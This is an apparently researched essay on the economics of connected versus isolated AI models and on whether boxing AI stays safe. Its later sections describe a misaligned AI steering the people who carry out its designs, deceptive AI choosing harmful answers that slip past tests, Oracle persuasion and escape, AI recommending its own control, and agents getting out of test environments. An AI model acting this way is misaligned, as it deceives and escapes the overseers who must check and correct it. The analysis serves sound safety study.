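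An AI with internet access but no robots could do most of what an employee does from home. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, Matthew Barnett estimates what this would be worth. He used GPT-4o to sort the tasks in a large American database of occupations and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. He then assumed that AI multiplied the supply of remote work by 100 to 1,000 and that half of the displaced workers moved to in-person jobs.

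With an elasticity of 0.5, the American economy would roughly double. Nearly unlimited remote work would multiply output by about 1.5, and the extra people in other jobs would add about another quarter. With an elasticity of 10, the economy would grow more than tenfold. Barnett thinks the larger figure is more likely, mainly because economic output fell by only about 9% when about a third of American workers switched to working from home during the COVID pandemic. This suggests to him that remote work can easily replace work done in person.

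Critics dispute this reading of the pandemic. The tasks that moved online were presumably the easiest to move, so their success is weak evidence about plumbing or surgery. Government spending also supported the economy. An elasticity estimated from a modest change may not hold when remote labour increases a thousandfold. Cheap remote work might first replace a lot of office work, leaving an economy that depends more and more on bricklayers. In one critic's model, the elasticity starts at about 10, but output still stops growing at about 2.3 times its original level. Barnett acknowledges that the pandemic figures could also be explained by many people having done remote-capable work in offices all along. He replies that AI could then automate more of the economy than his 34% suggests, so the gains would still be large.

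*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives much smaller figures for the near future. It assumes an elasticity of 0.5, limits AI's effects to cognitive work and leaves out rapid advances in robotics. In its three scenarios, the American economy in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% larger than it would be without AI. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% in every scenario, because physical tasks still slow research down. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably an underestimate, since they look only as far as 2030 and leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

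Longer forecasts differ just as widely. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that growth won't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that slow down all the others. In the fastest scenario he and Christopher Tonetti consider, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner, and so forecasts growth of 30% or more by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

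None of these forecasts is about isolated models. Barnett's definition of remote work includes an internet connection, and a lot of remote work is emails, calls and meetings with people outside the organisation. Suppose, as an illustration, that half of the remote tasks need such live contact and nobody relays the messages. An isolated AI could then automate 17% of all tasks instead of 34%. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same movement of workers, the economy would grow by about a third instead of nearly doubling.

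## What customers get from connected and from disconnected models

The assumption that half of remote work needs live contact was only an illustration, but what customers already buy gives some real evidence. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 without selling advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so the money came from people and organisations that wanted to use its models. About 80% of its revenue comes from businesses, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Nearly all these customers reach the models over a network, so AI without a network might seem to be worth very little.

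### Three kinds of connection in one product

A bookkeeper might ask an AI model to check a spreadsheet of foreign invoices. Her request travels over the internet to the data centre where the model runs. The model may look up today's exchange rates on the web. It then corrects the spreadsheet on her computer.

Her request goes over the internet only because the developer keeps the model on its own machines. If her company ran a copy on its own computers, the same request would get the same answer. Correcting the spreadsheet requires access to her files, which are already inside the company. Only the exchange rates come from outside, and someone could bring in a list each morning.

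| What the customer wants | What has to come from outside | Could it run in a closed network? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing code | New software packages, now and then | Yes |
| Drafting reports and emails | Recent facts that aren't in the files | Mostly |
| Answering staff questions about company policy | Nothing | Yes |
| News and current prices | Nearly everything | Only as well as the last delivery |
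| Booking a flight or sending an email | A live exchange with someone else's computer | No, unless a person does the last step |

A model in a closed network is a little less isolated than one whose questions and answers people carry by hand, because staff can use it from their desks. But it can't connect to anything outside that network.

### What people use AI for

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations with Claude by their main product, excluding those in the coding agent Claude Code. About a third ended in something conversational, such as an explanation or advice, another third in a written product such as a report, and a sixth in code or other technical work. Work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%), email drafts (7%), and analyses and summaries (6%).

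A model can write most of these from its memory and whatever the user gives it. But the categories don't show how often Claude searched the web, so we can't conclude that five-sixths of the conversations needed no connection. People ask for the news most often at 7 a.m., and a copy of the web saved the day before wouldn't include that morning's news. Tax questions were eight times as common just before the American filing deadline in April as on an average day in May, but a stored copy of the tax rules could answer many of them.

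ChatGPT's users seem to rely more on fresh information. Aaron Chatterji, then OpenAI's chief economist, and colleagues reported in September 2025 that requests for information had grown in a year from 14% to 24% of messages. Most messages were unrelated to work. Disconnecting a model may therefore hurt consumer use more than business use, although many requests are for information that hasn't changed in years.

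Revenue is easiest to trace in coding. Anthropic (2026) put Claude Code's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at over $2.5 billion in February, more than double the figure at the start of the year. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates that two rival coding products, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, were at about $2 billion and $1 billion around the same time.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it hit a $30 billion revenue run rate* attributes Anthropic's growth very largely to Claude Code. That seems too strong, since Claude Code made up less than a fifth of the company's $14 billion run rate in February. But other companies also build coding products on Claude, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding was still the top use on Anthropic's own chat site that month, at 35%. Coding therefore brings in more than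 Claude Code's own revenue, though we can't tell from these figures how much more.

Claude Code reads a customer's files, edits them, runs tests and leaves the changes for someone to review. The sandbox experiments showed that a disconnected computer can do all of this if the model is on it too. So one of the best-selling AI products of 2026 depends on a connection mainly because Anthropic doesn't distribute copies of Claude. Programmers working offline would still need the web when a package was out of date, and someone would have to deploy the finished software.

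#### Anthropic as its own customer

According to Anthropic's stock market filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic owns the model, the code and the engineers' tools, so it could in principle do most of this work on its own network with no outside connection.

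These numbers are a poor measure of how much faster Anthropic develops AI. The filing doesn't define what counts as a contribution. And if output per engineer rose 45-fold and Claude wrote exactly 90% of it, each engineer would still be writing 4.5 times as much code as in 2024, which would be odd. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for engineers to be writing only as much as before. Perhaps it is that high, or perhaps the count includes a lot of code that nobody would have written by hand.

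Office work brings in much less per person. Enterprise users who don't write code spend under $75 a month on average, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Anthropic's product for them, Cowork, can read files and operate the applications on a user's computer. Whether it could work in a closed network depends on the applications. It could use a spreadsheet program on the company's own machines, but not an online advertising account.

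In the filing's own showcase example, NASA engineers used Claude Code to plan and write driving commands for the Perseverance rover, which then made the first AI-planned drive on Mars. Claude had no link to the rover. The engineers checked the commands and transmitted them, as they do with commands that people write.

### ChatGPT on a nuclear weapons computer

Some customers already use models that can't reach the internet, usually because their data is too sensitive to send anywhere. The best-documented case is Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains American nuclear weapons and runs such models on its Venado supercomputer.

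In May 2025, OpenAI staff arrived at the laboratory with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of o3, then one of the company's best reasoning models. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* describes the delivery and confirms that the laboratory's computers are not connected to the internet. Scientists type questions at their desks, much as they would with the public version. The laboratory shares the supercomputer with Sandia and Lawrence Livermore.

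Venado moved to a classified network that summer. Its planned research subjects included the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The United States conducted more than a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and the results make up much of the evidence weapons scientists have. Scientific American describes a related government plan to have AI search old weapons records, some on film or in handwritten notes.

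In this case, isolation gives the model access to more information, because no laboratory would give classified test data to a model on the public internet. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of a company's unpublished designs or a hospital's patient records.

Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for the disconnected model was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". That is good evidence that scientists find such a model useful, but it doesn't show how much more research they finish. The laboratory has published no comparison with a connected model, and much of the work is secret.

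The move also disrupted work that did not need secrecy. In its first year, researchers had used Venado for open research into materials, diseases and the electricity grid, and moving it to the classified network cut off a number of these projects. Los Alamos planned two new machines partly for that reason, one for weapons and one for less secret science.

The model was also slightly out of date when the laboratory announced it on 28 August 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier, and the public could therefore use a newer model than the country's weapons scientists had on Venado. Carrying in another briefcase of model weights would fix this, so the delay comes from security procedures and contracts.

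### Air-gapped products and open models

Microsoft and Google sell AI models that run without an internet connection. In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it had put GPT-4 in an air-gapped cloud for American intelligence agencies, one physically separate from outside networks. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them, which kept secrets out of its weights. In August 2025, Google made its Gemini models generally available on an air-gapped version of its cloud that runs in the customer's own building. Singaporean government agencies were among the early customers.

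These sales show that large companies consider disconnected AI worth building and supporting. They are much weaker evidence of how it compares with connected AI, because most buyers aren't choosing between the two. An intelligence agency, for example, often has to use a disconnected model or go without one.

Organisations can also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on their own computers. A hospital might use one to summarise patient records without sending them to anyone. In 2025, Thomas Buckley, Arjun Manrai and colleagues at Harvard Medical School reported testing one such model, Llama 3.1, on 70 difficult published cases. Its suggestions included the right diagnosis in 70% of them, compared with 64% for GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the result shows that a hospital can keep its records in the building without necessarily getting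 worse answers.

A disconnected model is often a weaker one. In the machining tests, for example, Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough for a company to run itself, did far worse than GPT-6 Astra unless it had specialised software around it. A company that finds the best online model far better than its own small one has mostly measured the difference between the models. To measure the value of the connection, it would have to test the same model with and without one.

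Running a model privately also costs a small customer more than using an online service. Suppose a server costs $300,000, before electricity and staff, and lasts three years. Online service for an office worker at $75 a month costs $2,700 over that time, so the server costs as much as service for about 111 workers. A firm with 30 office workers would pay much less for the online service, while one with 2,000 might save money with the server if it could handle their use. Programmers use far more computing, so fewer of them would justify the expense.

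An online provider can also keep its machines in use for more of the day by serving customers in different time zones, such as Tokyo and New York. A private server used 40 hours a week is idle for the other 128, which a large laboratory like Los Alamos can tolerate more easily than a small business like a dentist's office.

### When the connection is the product

An AI travel agent is not much use if it can't reach an airline. A model in a closed network could still work out from last week's timetable that changing planes in Madrid is better than waiting six hours in Paris, and this may be the difficult part of planning the trip. But seats and fares change by the minute, and the customer is paying for a booked ticket. She loses most of the convenience if she has to check every fare and type in her passport number herself.

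A disconnected model can tell a shopper which kind of washing machine suits a small flat, but not which shop has one in stock this afternoon.

Email falls in between. The drafts that make up 7% of Claude's work conversations need no outside connection, since a person can press the send button. An agent that answers routine messages overnight does need one, and it is useful because nobody has to look at each reply, which also makes it risky. A person can approve one important email in ten seconds, but someone who has to approve 400 trivial ones gains very little from the agent.

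Waymo sells rides in cars that a computer steers through traffic, so the cars can't count as isolated by any definition. The computer is in the car, however, and makes split-second decisions without waiting for a reply from a data centre. The network carries bookings, map updates and occasional requests to human staff for guidance in unclear situations.

Even that limited dependence can cause trouble. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop. But many of them sent staff a request to confirm this, the requests formed a backlog, and some cars stopped and blocked the road. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most of them handled the outage.

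### Reed's Goodhart Singularity

Connections may also matter because AI systems could need customers in order to improve. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects AI to drastically accelerate progress soon. Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) argues against the common expectation that AI systems, once they can do AI research, will quickly become superhuman at nearly everything without leaving the data centre.

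The name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks models shut in a data centre would keep getting better at the tests available there, and everyone would mistake this for getting better at the work the tests are meant to measure.

Reed starts from the observation that AI systems, like people, become good at what they practise. They can pass a bar exam without being able to work as lawyers. One company that builds training exercises for AI has said that each exercise takes an engineer roughly a week to build and is meant to correct a single failure seen in a leading model. To Reed, this doesn't look like a general intelligence that picks up new skills without being trained on each one.

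To learn how to do a job, a model needs records of the work itself, and for most jobs these don't exist. Programmers have left an enormous record because the code is the work. For negotiation or running a restaurant, there is mostly advice and commentary. Reed compares learning from this to learning chess from commentary on games without ever seeing the moves. He gives the example of Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude can write persuasively about the game but isn't very good at playing it.

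He thinks simulated practice doesn't solve the problem because a simulator's designers have to know what counts as success, and often nobody knows that until customers react. He draws on Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that markets bring out knowledge no central planner could collect. People don't know what they will pay for a new product until they see it on a shelf, so no file contains that information beforehand.

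Reed expects most economic skills to come from slow and expensive deployment in the real world. He exempts coding, along with some marketing, communications and legal work, where an AI company can be its own customer. He doesn't claim that superintelligence is impossible, and he calls his own claims bombastic.

#### Where internal checks are enough

Reed's exemption for coding also fits mathematics, though he doesn't mention it. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had no customers, and they could use a proof checker to find out whether they had succeeded. The exemption also fits the design of faster algorithms, and engineering where the physics is well understood. GPT-6 Astra improved its stent using only simulations, although a more complete simulation confirmed only part of the gain. AI could make a lot of progress in fields like these inside a data centre, and some of them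 matter a great deal.

Coding is a weaker example than it looks. Reed points out that the human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. Coding has the best internal checks of any field, so the problem must be worse where the only check is a model's opinion of its own work, such as a sales pitch.

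The brick robots fall between these cases, because the agents needed some contact with the real world but not much. The first designs all failed on the real course, as Reed would predict, but most of the later ones worked after the agents had received some simple measurements and videos.

#### Whether better learning could replace the data

The usual reply to Reed is that people learn a new job from far fewer examples than AI systems do, so a better learning method could let AI systems do the same. He answers that a thousandfold gain in efficiency is useless if there is no data. That is true, but having no data is an extreme case. If a system could learn from a thousand sales calls instead of a million, a developer could pay for those calls. Reed also doubts that AI researchers could perfect such a method in a data centre, because they would lack a varied set of real problems to test it on.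 That seems too pessimistic, since they could develop it on mathematics, code and games and then try it on a modest number of outside tasks.

Some data requirements have nothing to do with how well the learner learns. Suppose 10% of visitors to a shop's website buy something, and a model suggests a new design. To find out reliably whether the new design is better, the shop has to show each version to about

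n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

visitors, where p is the average share who buy and d is the difference between the versions. (This rule of thumb gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.) If the new design raises sales from 10% to 11%, n is about 15,000. No amount of intelligence makes 500 visitors enough, because chance alone would hide so small a difference.

However, a more intelligent model might come up with a design that raises sales to 15% of visitors, and then 700 visitors would be enough for each version. It might also rule out bad designs in advance by studying earlier tests. As with protein designs and clinical trials, better thinking reduces the amount of testing needed but doesn't eliminate it.

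Better learning methods don't remove delays either. A bank that wants to know whether its model picks good borrowers has to wait to see who repays. If the loans run for five years, even a method that needs only a hundred of them has to wait for their outcomes.

Reed's data centre is also more cut off than an isolated model has to be. He has in mind AI systems "largely separated from the rest of the economy", but an isolated model can still have thousands of customers. In the website example, the model needs the shop's customers but not a live connection to them, because the shop runs the test and reports how many people saw each version and how many bought something.

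The harder problem is how the developer learns from its customers. Sacra argues that Claude Code's large base of programmers gives Anthropic constant feedback. Los Alamos can't send its conversations about plutonium to OpenAI, and a hospital may not be allowed to share its records. A developer that sold only to closed networks might have many satisfied customers and still learn little from them. It could train a separate copy at each site, but what one hospital's copy learned would not help the next hospital. Or it could ask customers to describe failures in general terms, which is how makers of medical equipment and aircraft already learn about many of their products' failures.

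## Whether isolation stays safe once the answers are used

A hospital or a weapons laboratory installs a disconnected model because it wants to act on the answers. If the model is misaligned, a harmful answer could do its damage through the people who follow it, without any network. Yudkowsky and Soares think this defeats the purpose of isolation. Their argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* has roughly these steps:

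1. An AI that can't affect the world in any way is safe but useless.
2. To get new technology from a superhuman AI, people have to carry out instructions that they don't fully understand.
3. People who do this serve as the AI's arms and legs.
4. An AI with arms and legs can use them for its own purposes as well as for its users'.
5. So an isolated AI stops being safe once it becomes useful.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the person who carries out the AI's instructions Alice. Their argument doesn't depend on the AI talking Alice into releasing it, though readers often take it that way. Alice might keep the computer sealed and build exactly what the AI designed, and the danger would be in the thing she built. Yudkowsky and Soares do think a clever enough AI could probably persuade her, and Yudkowsky once won a $20 bet by playing the AI in a private chat and persuading the other player to let him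 out. The argument applies only to an AI whose aims conflict with people's, and both writers accept that people could in principle build one that wants good outcomes.

### How far Alice is the AI's hands

The first step is true of their example, a computer under a dozen metres of concrete, but usefulness and danger both come in degrees. If the drug team has two compounds and can afford to test only one, a one-word answer from a good model might save a year of work, and it is hard to see how that word could cause a catastrophe. A complete factory design, with all its control software, could do far more harm.

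The second step holds for only some inventions, because an idea can be hard to find but easy to understand. Researchers overlooked the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome until Swanson noticed it, but it takes two sentences to explain. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of technology so advanced that checking it would be like inspecting a machine from an alien civilisation with a strong incentive to deceive us. For inventions like that, they are probably right that Alice wouldn't understand what she was doing. She could ask the AI to explain, but the explanation would come from the same source as the design. The independent writer Gwern repeats Stuart Armstrong's warning, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that a summary may leave out the drawback people would care about most.

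Alice can also refuse an instruction, ask a toxicologist, demand a simpler design or build a small version first. These options protect her if she can tell a harmful instruction from a helpful one. Gwern expects this protection to weaken, because people check a system's answers less as they come to trust it. After 500 good answers, Alice may approve the next one without reading it.

Isolating an AI protects its user very little if she can't tell helpful designs from harmful ones. Whether she can tell depends largely on what she asked for.

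### Answers that people can check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If an AI reports that 8,051 = 83 × 97, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers, whatever the AI's motives. Similarly, readers of a proof in Lean have to trust the proof checker and make sure that the theorem means what they think it means, but they don't have to trust the author.

Proofs give less assurance about physical things. Russell (2019) explains in *Human Compatible* that a proof about the real world holds only if its assumptions are true there. For example, an engineer may calculate the forces in a structure by treating a beam as perfectly rigid, which works well if the real beam hardly bends. But if huge forces push on the beam from both ends, a slight bend increases the sideways force, which bends the beam further. The structure may then collapse even though the calculation contained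 no mistake, because the real beam was not perfectly rigid.

People therefore rely on tests for physical things. Regulators don't need to trust a drug's inventor, and they assume that the company wants the drug approved. If none of the n patients in a trial suffers a particular harm, a common rule of thumb puts the true rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So a trial of 3,000 patients in which nobody suffers the harm can rule out a rate much above one in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 could still suffer that harm, which is why doctors keep reporting side effects after approval.

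This reasoning assumes that nobody chose the drug for its ability to pass the trial. Suppose a set of tests catches 99% of harmful designs. If an AI makes an occasional honest mistake, the tests will nearly always find it. But a misaligned AI might consider 1,000 harmful designs. If each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%.

A test can be very good at catching accidental errors and still give little protection against deliberate deception. If some harmful answer would pass the test, a deceptive AI that could predict the results would propose that answer. The proof checker Lean gives better protection because, barring bugs, it accepts no invalid proofs.

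How easily an answer can hide harm also matters. A typical drug molecule has a few dozen atoms, and chemists can work out their arrangement. Doctors can test the drug on a few volunteers before giving it to thousands, and they can stop if it causes harm. A control program with 50 on/off inputs has 2⁵⁰ possible input combinations, which would take about 36 years to test at a million a second. A deliberate fault could appear in only one of them, whereas an accidental fault will often appear in many.

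| Answer | Check that doesn't rely on trusting the AI | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a theorem | A proof checker, and people who read the statement | Someone misuses a true result |
| Short program with an exact specification | A proof that the program meets it | The specification leaves something out |
| Drug candidate | Laboratory tests, then trials in stages | A harm is rare or takes years to appear |
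| Simple mechanical part | An engineer's own calculation and a load test | Someone uses it in untested conditions |
| Long-term advice to a government | Comparison with what happens years later | The damage comes before the evidence |
| Large design that nobody understands | Tests of a tiny fraction of its behaviour | Almost anything |

Isolation can therefore keep much of its safety value when people use a model for mathematics, algorithms, individual drug or material candidates, and engineering whose calculations they can redo themselves. These uses include a lot of valuable research, but not the alien machine, unless people can get the same benefit from a design made of parts they understand.

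Code for training the next AI system is particularly worrying, because an isolated model that helps write it can influence a successor that may not be isolated. Claude already writes so much of Anthropic's code that people probably can't read every line closely.

Checking whether an answer is correct also doesn't prevent misuse. People could easily verify a fast method for factoring very large numbers by trying it, but the method would break some of the encryption that protects online banking. Gwern similarly argues that people could misuse answers from a question-answering AI that is itself perfectly safe.

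### Question-answering AI

Several researchers have proposed making AI safer by restricting what it can do. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an Oracle AI that can only answer questions, and thought even this might not be safe. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. He argued in an early essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, that a very powerful AI that doesn't share people's values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions".

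Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to design an Oracle that would be safe in the worst case. They assume it is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape, and that at least one possible answer would lead someone to release it. They propose removing either the reward for giving that answer or the opportunity to give it.

Their counterfactual Oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the drug team asks how strongly a compound will bind to the protein. For one question in a hundred, chosen at random, software hides the answer, the laboratory measures the binding, and the software scores the hidden answer. For the other 99, the Oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

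R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the software hides the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the measured value, o is the Oracle's answer, and S is a score such as −(F − o)². On average this score is highest when o equals the expected value of F, so an honest estimate is the best strategy. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because the Oracle has already received its zero by the time anyone could act on it.

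This design can't be used for open-ended questions, because software has to be able to score the answer. People also have to actually run the hidden tests. The answers describe what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies in a simulation where publishing a forecast influenced the outcome. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 once investors had read a forecast of 6. The network's errors fell to zero for the unread forecasts but not for the published ones. This difference wouldn't matter for the drug team, because a compound binds just as strongly whether or not anyone reads the prediction.

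Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth Oracle may only pick from a list of answers that people consider safe. Choosing one of 1,024 compounds takes 10 bits, while writing out a protein of 100 amino acids takes about 432, since each position has 20 possibilities. The Oracle could therefore choose among designs that other software had produced, but it couldn't write a new one. They think it could still answer quite subtle questions, such as which research project to fund. People would fund its choice along with a randomly chosen project, and reward the Oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

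The drug team might try to get a longer answer by asking two of these Oracles for half each. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that two harmless halves could combine into a dangerous message, so people need a way to verify each half before asking for the next. The reward for each question also has to depend on that question alone, or a single Oracle could spread such a message over many answers.

Russell recommends something similar for an emergency. If people knew that superintelligence was only ten years away, he would have developers build an Oracle with no internet access and tightly limited answers instead of a general-purpose agent. The Oracle could not act or converse freely, but it could still answer questions that fit the limits. He recognises that even this Oracle would have reasons to seek more computing power and control over the questions. In the longer term, he proposes building machines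 that remain uncertain about what people want, and so ask permission and accept correction.

### Services, tools and a scientist without goals

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes replacing the single all-purpose agent with a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task (*Reframing Superintelligence*, 2019). He claims that together these services could do anything a general agent could, at a superintelligent level, including developing new services. One of his examples is a system that could translate far better than any human without having plans of its own.

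For engineering, Drexler suggests splitting a design into smaller tasks and having people oversee the process. This might give engineers pieces they can check instead of one large unexplained design. It is unclear whether people could still understand the pieces of a superhuman design. Drexler worries less than Armstrong and O'Rourke about several AI systems working together against their users, which he thinks people can easily prevent. But he acknowledges that AI services could help malicious people, including someone who wants to build a dangerous agent.

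In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) would allow very capable AI as long as it doesn't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He calls such systems "Tool AI" and claims they could transform medicine, speed up science, and improve education and democratic government. AlphaFold would qualify because it is extremely good at one thing. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had no live web access, but they probably would not qualify, because they worked by themselves for days and the model behind them had broad abilities. A cautious government could require both Aguirre's restriction and isolation.

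Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would have no goals. It would only explain data and answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) claim that it could still propose hypotheses and design good experiments without being an agent. It could also check the actions of AI agents before they take effect, and help researchers build more intelligent AI safely.

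In July 2026, Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, published a mathematical argument for the design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. Training rewards the system for good explanations and never for the real-world effects of its answers. Separate, inspectable code handles searches and other tools, so the design doesn't necessarily rule out internet access.

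If this works, it would remove the worst problem with testing. A predictor with no goals for what happens after it answers has no reason to choose a harmful design that would pass every test. Its mistakes would be accidents, which laboratory tests and trials are good at catching. LawZero says the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small under its stated assumptions. It also says the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated unintentional errors or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor.

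Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he is "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026) reports that critics doubt the design would work so well in practice. They add that frontier models are improving so quickly, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

### Why companies connect their models anyway

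Even if one of these designs works, companies may not want to use it. Gwern argues that users want results more than advice. For example, people would rather be driven to their destination than given excellent directions. Involving a person also slows things down, which is a serious handicap in areas such as high-speed trading.

People can also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that from around 2007, teams increasingly won because a human on the opposing team made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

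Gwern's second argument is that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to examine, how long to think and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often finish with far fewer patients than one that follows a fixed plan. An agent can also choose to do nothing, so given enough data to learn when that is best, it should never do worse than a tool.

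This second argument mostly supports autonomy, which an isolated model can also have. Gwern's argument about speed and convenience is the better case for a live connection, because customers lose both when a person has to carry out every action.

The AI's advice may also encourage people to give it more control. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a good plan uses the most effective resources available, and the AI is one of them. If someone asks it for the best way to run a company, it may honestly recommend putting itself in charge.

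Companies have behaved much as Gwern predicted. In March 2023 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT browse the web and use other companies' services through plugins. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser. By 2026 Anthropic had also released Cowork for office computers and a preview of its Model Hardware Standard for laboratory instruments. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, companies make their models more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

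Isolation also sometimes fails even when companies want it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments. All the calculations about what Alice can check assume that the model affects the world only through her, so a developer first has to make sure of that.

The commercial pressure to connect AI systems to the outside world is strong, but it depends on the kind of decision. Drexler argues that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. An hour of human review delays a month-long plan by about 0.1%, but it would ruin a trade that has to happen within a millisecond. The most dangerous decisions are often large and infrequent, so in many cases human review would slow a company down very little. The harder cases are those in which a rival gains an advantage every day by taking thousands of small actions without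 review.

Companies also have some reasons to cooperate on safety. Russell imagines a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. The headlines would put every maker of domestic robots out of business, so they all have an interest in common safety standards. But he notes that competition over self-driving cars has rewarded impressive demonstrations more than careful engineering.

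Governments can also change the incentives. Aguirre wants strict liability for companies whose systems combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and legal protection for those that build more limited ones. Suppose a company could earn an extra $300 million a year by connecting its model. A 1% annual chance of paying $30 billion in damages would cancel the gain. Liability works only if the company could pay the damages and there are survivors to sue it. For the worst risks, a government would have to forbid the connection in advance.
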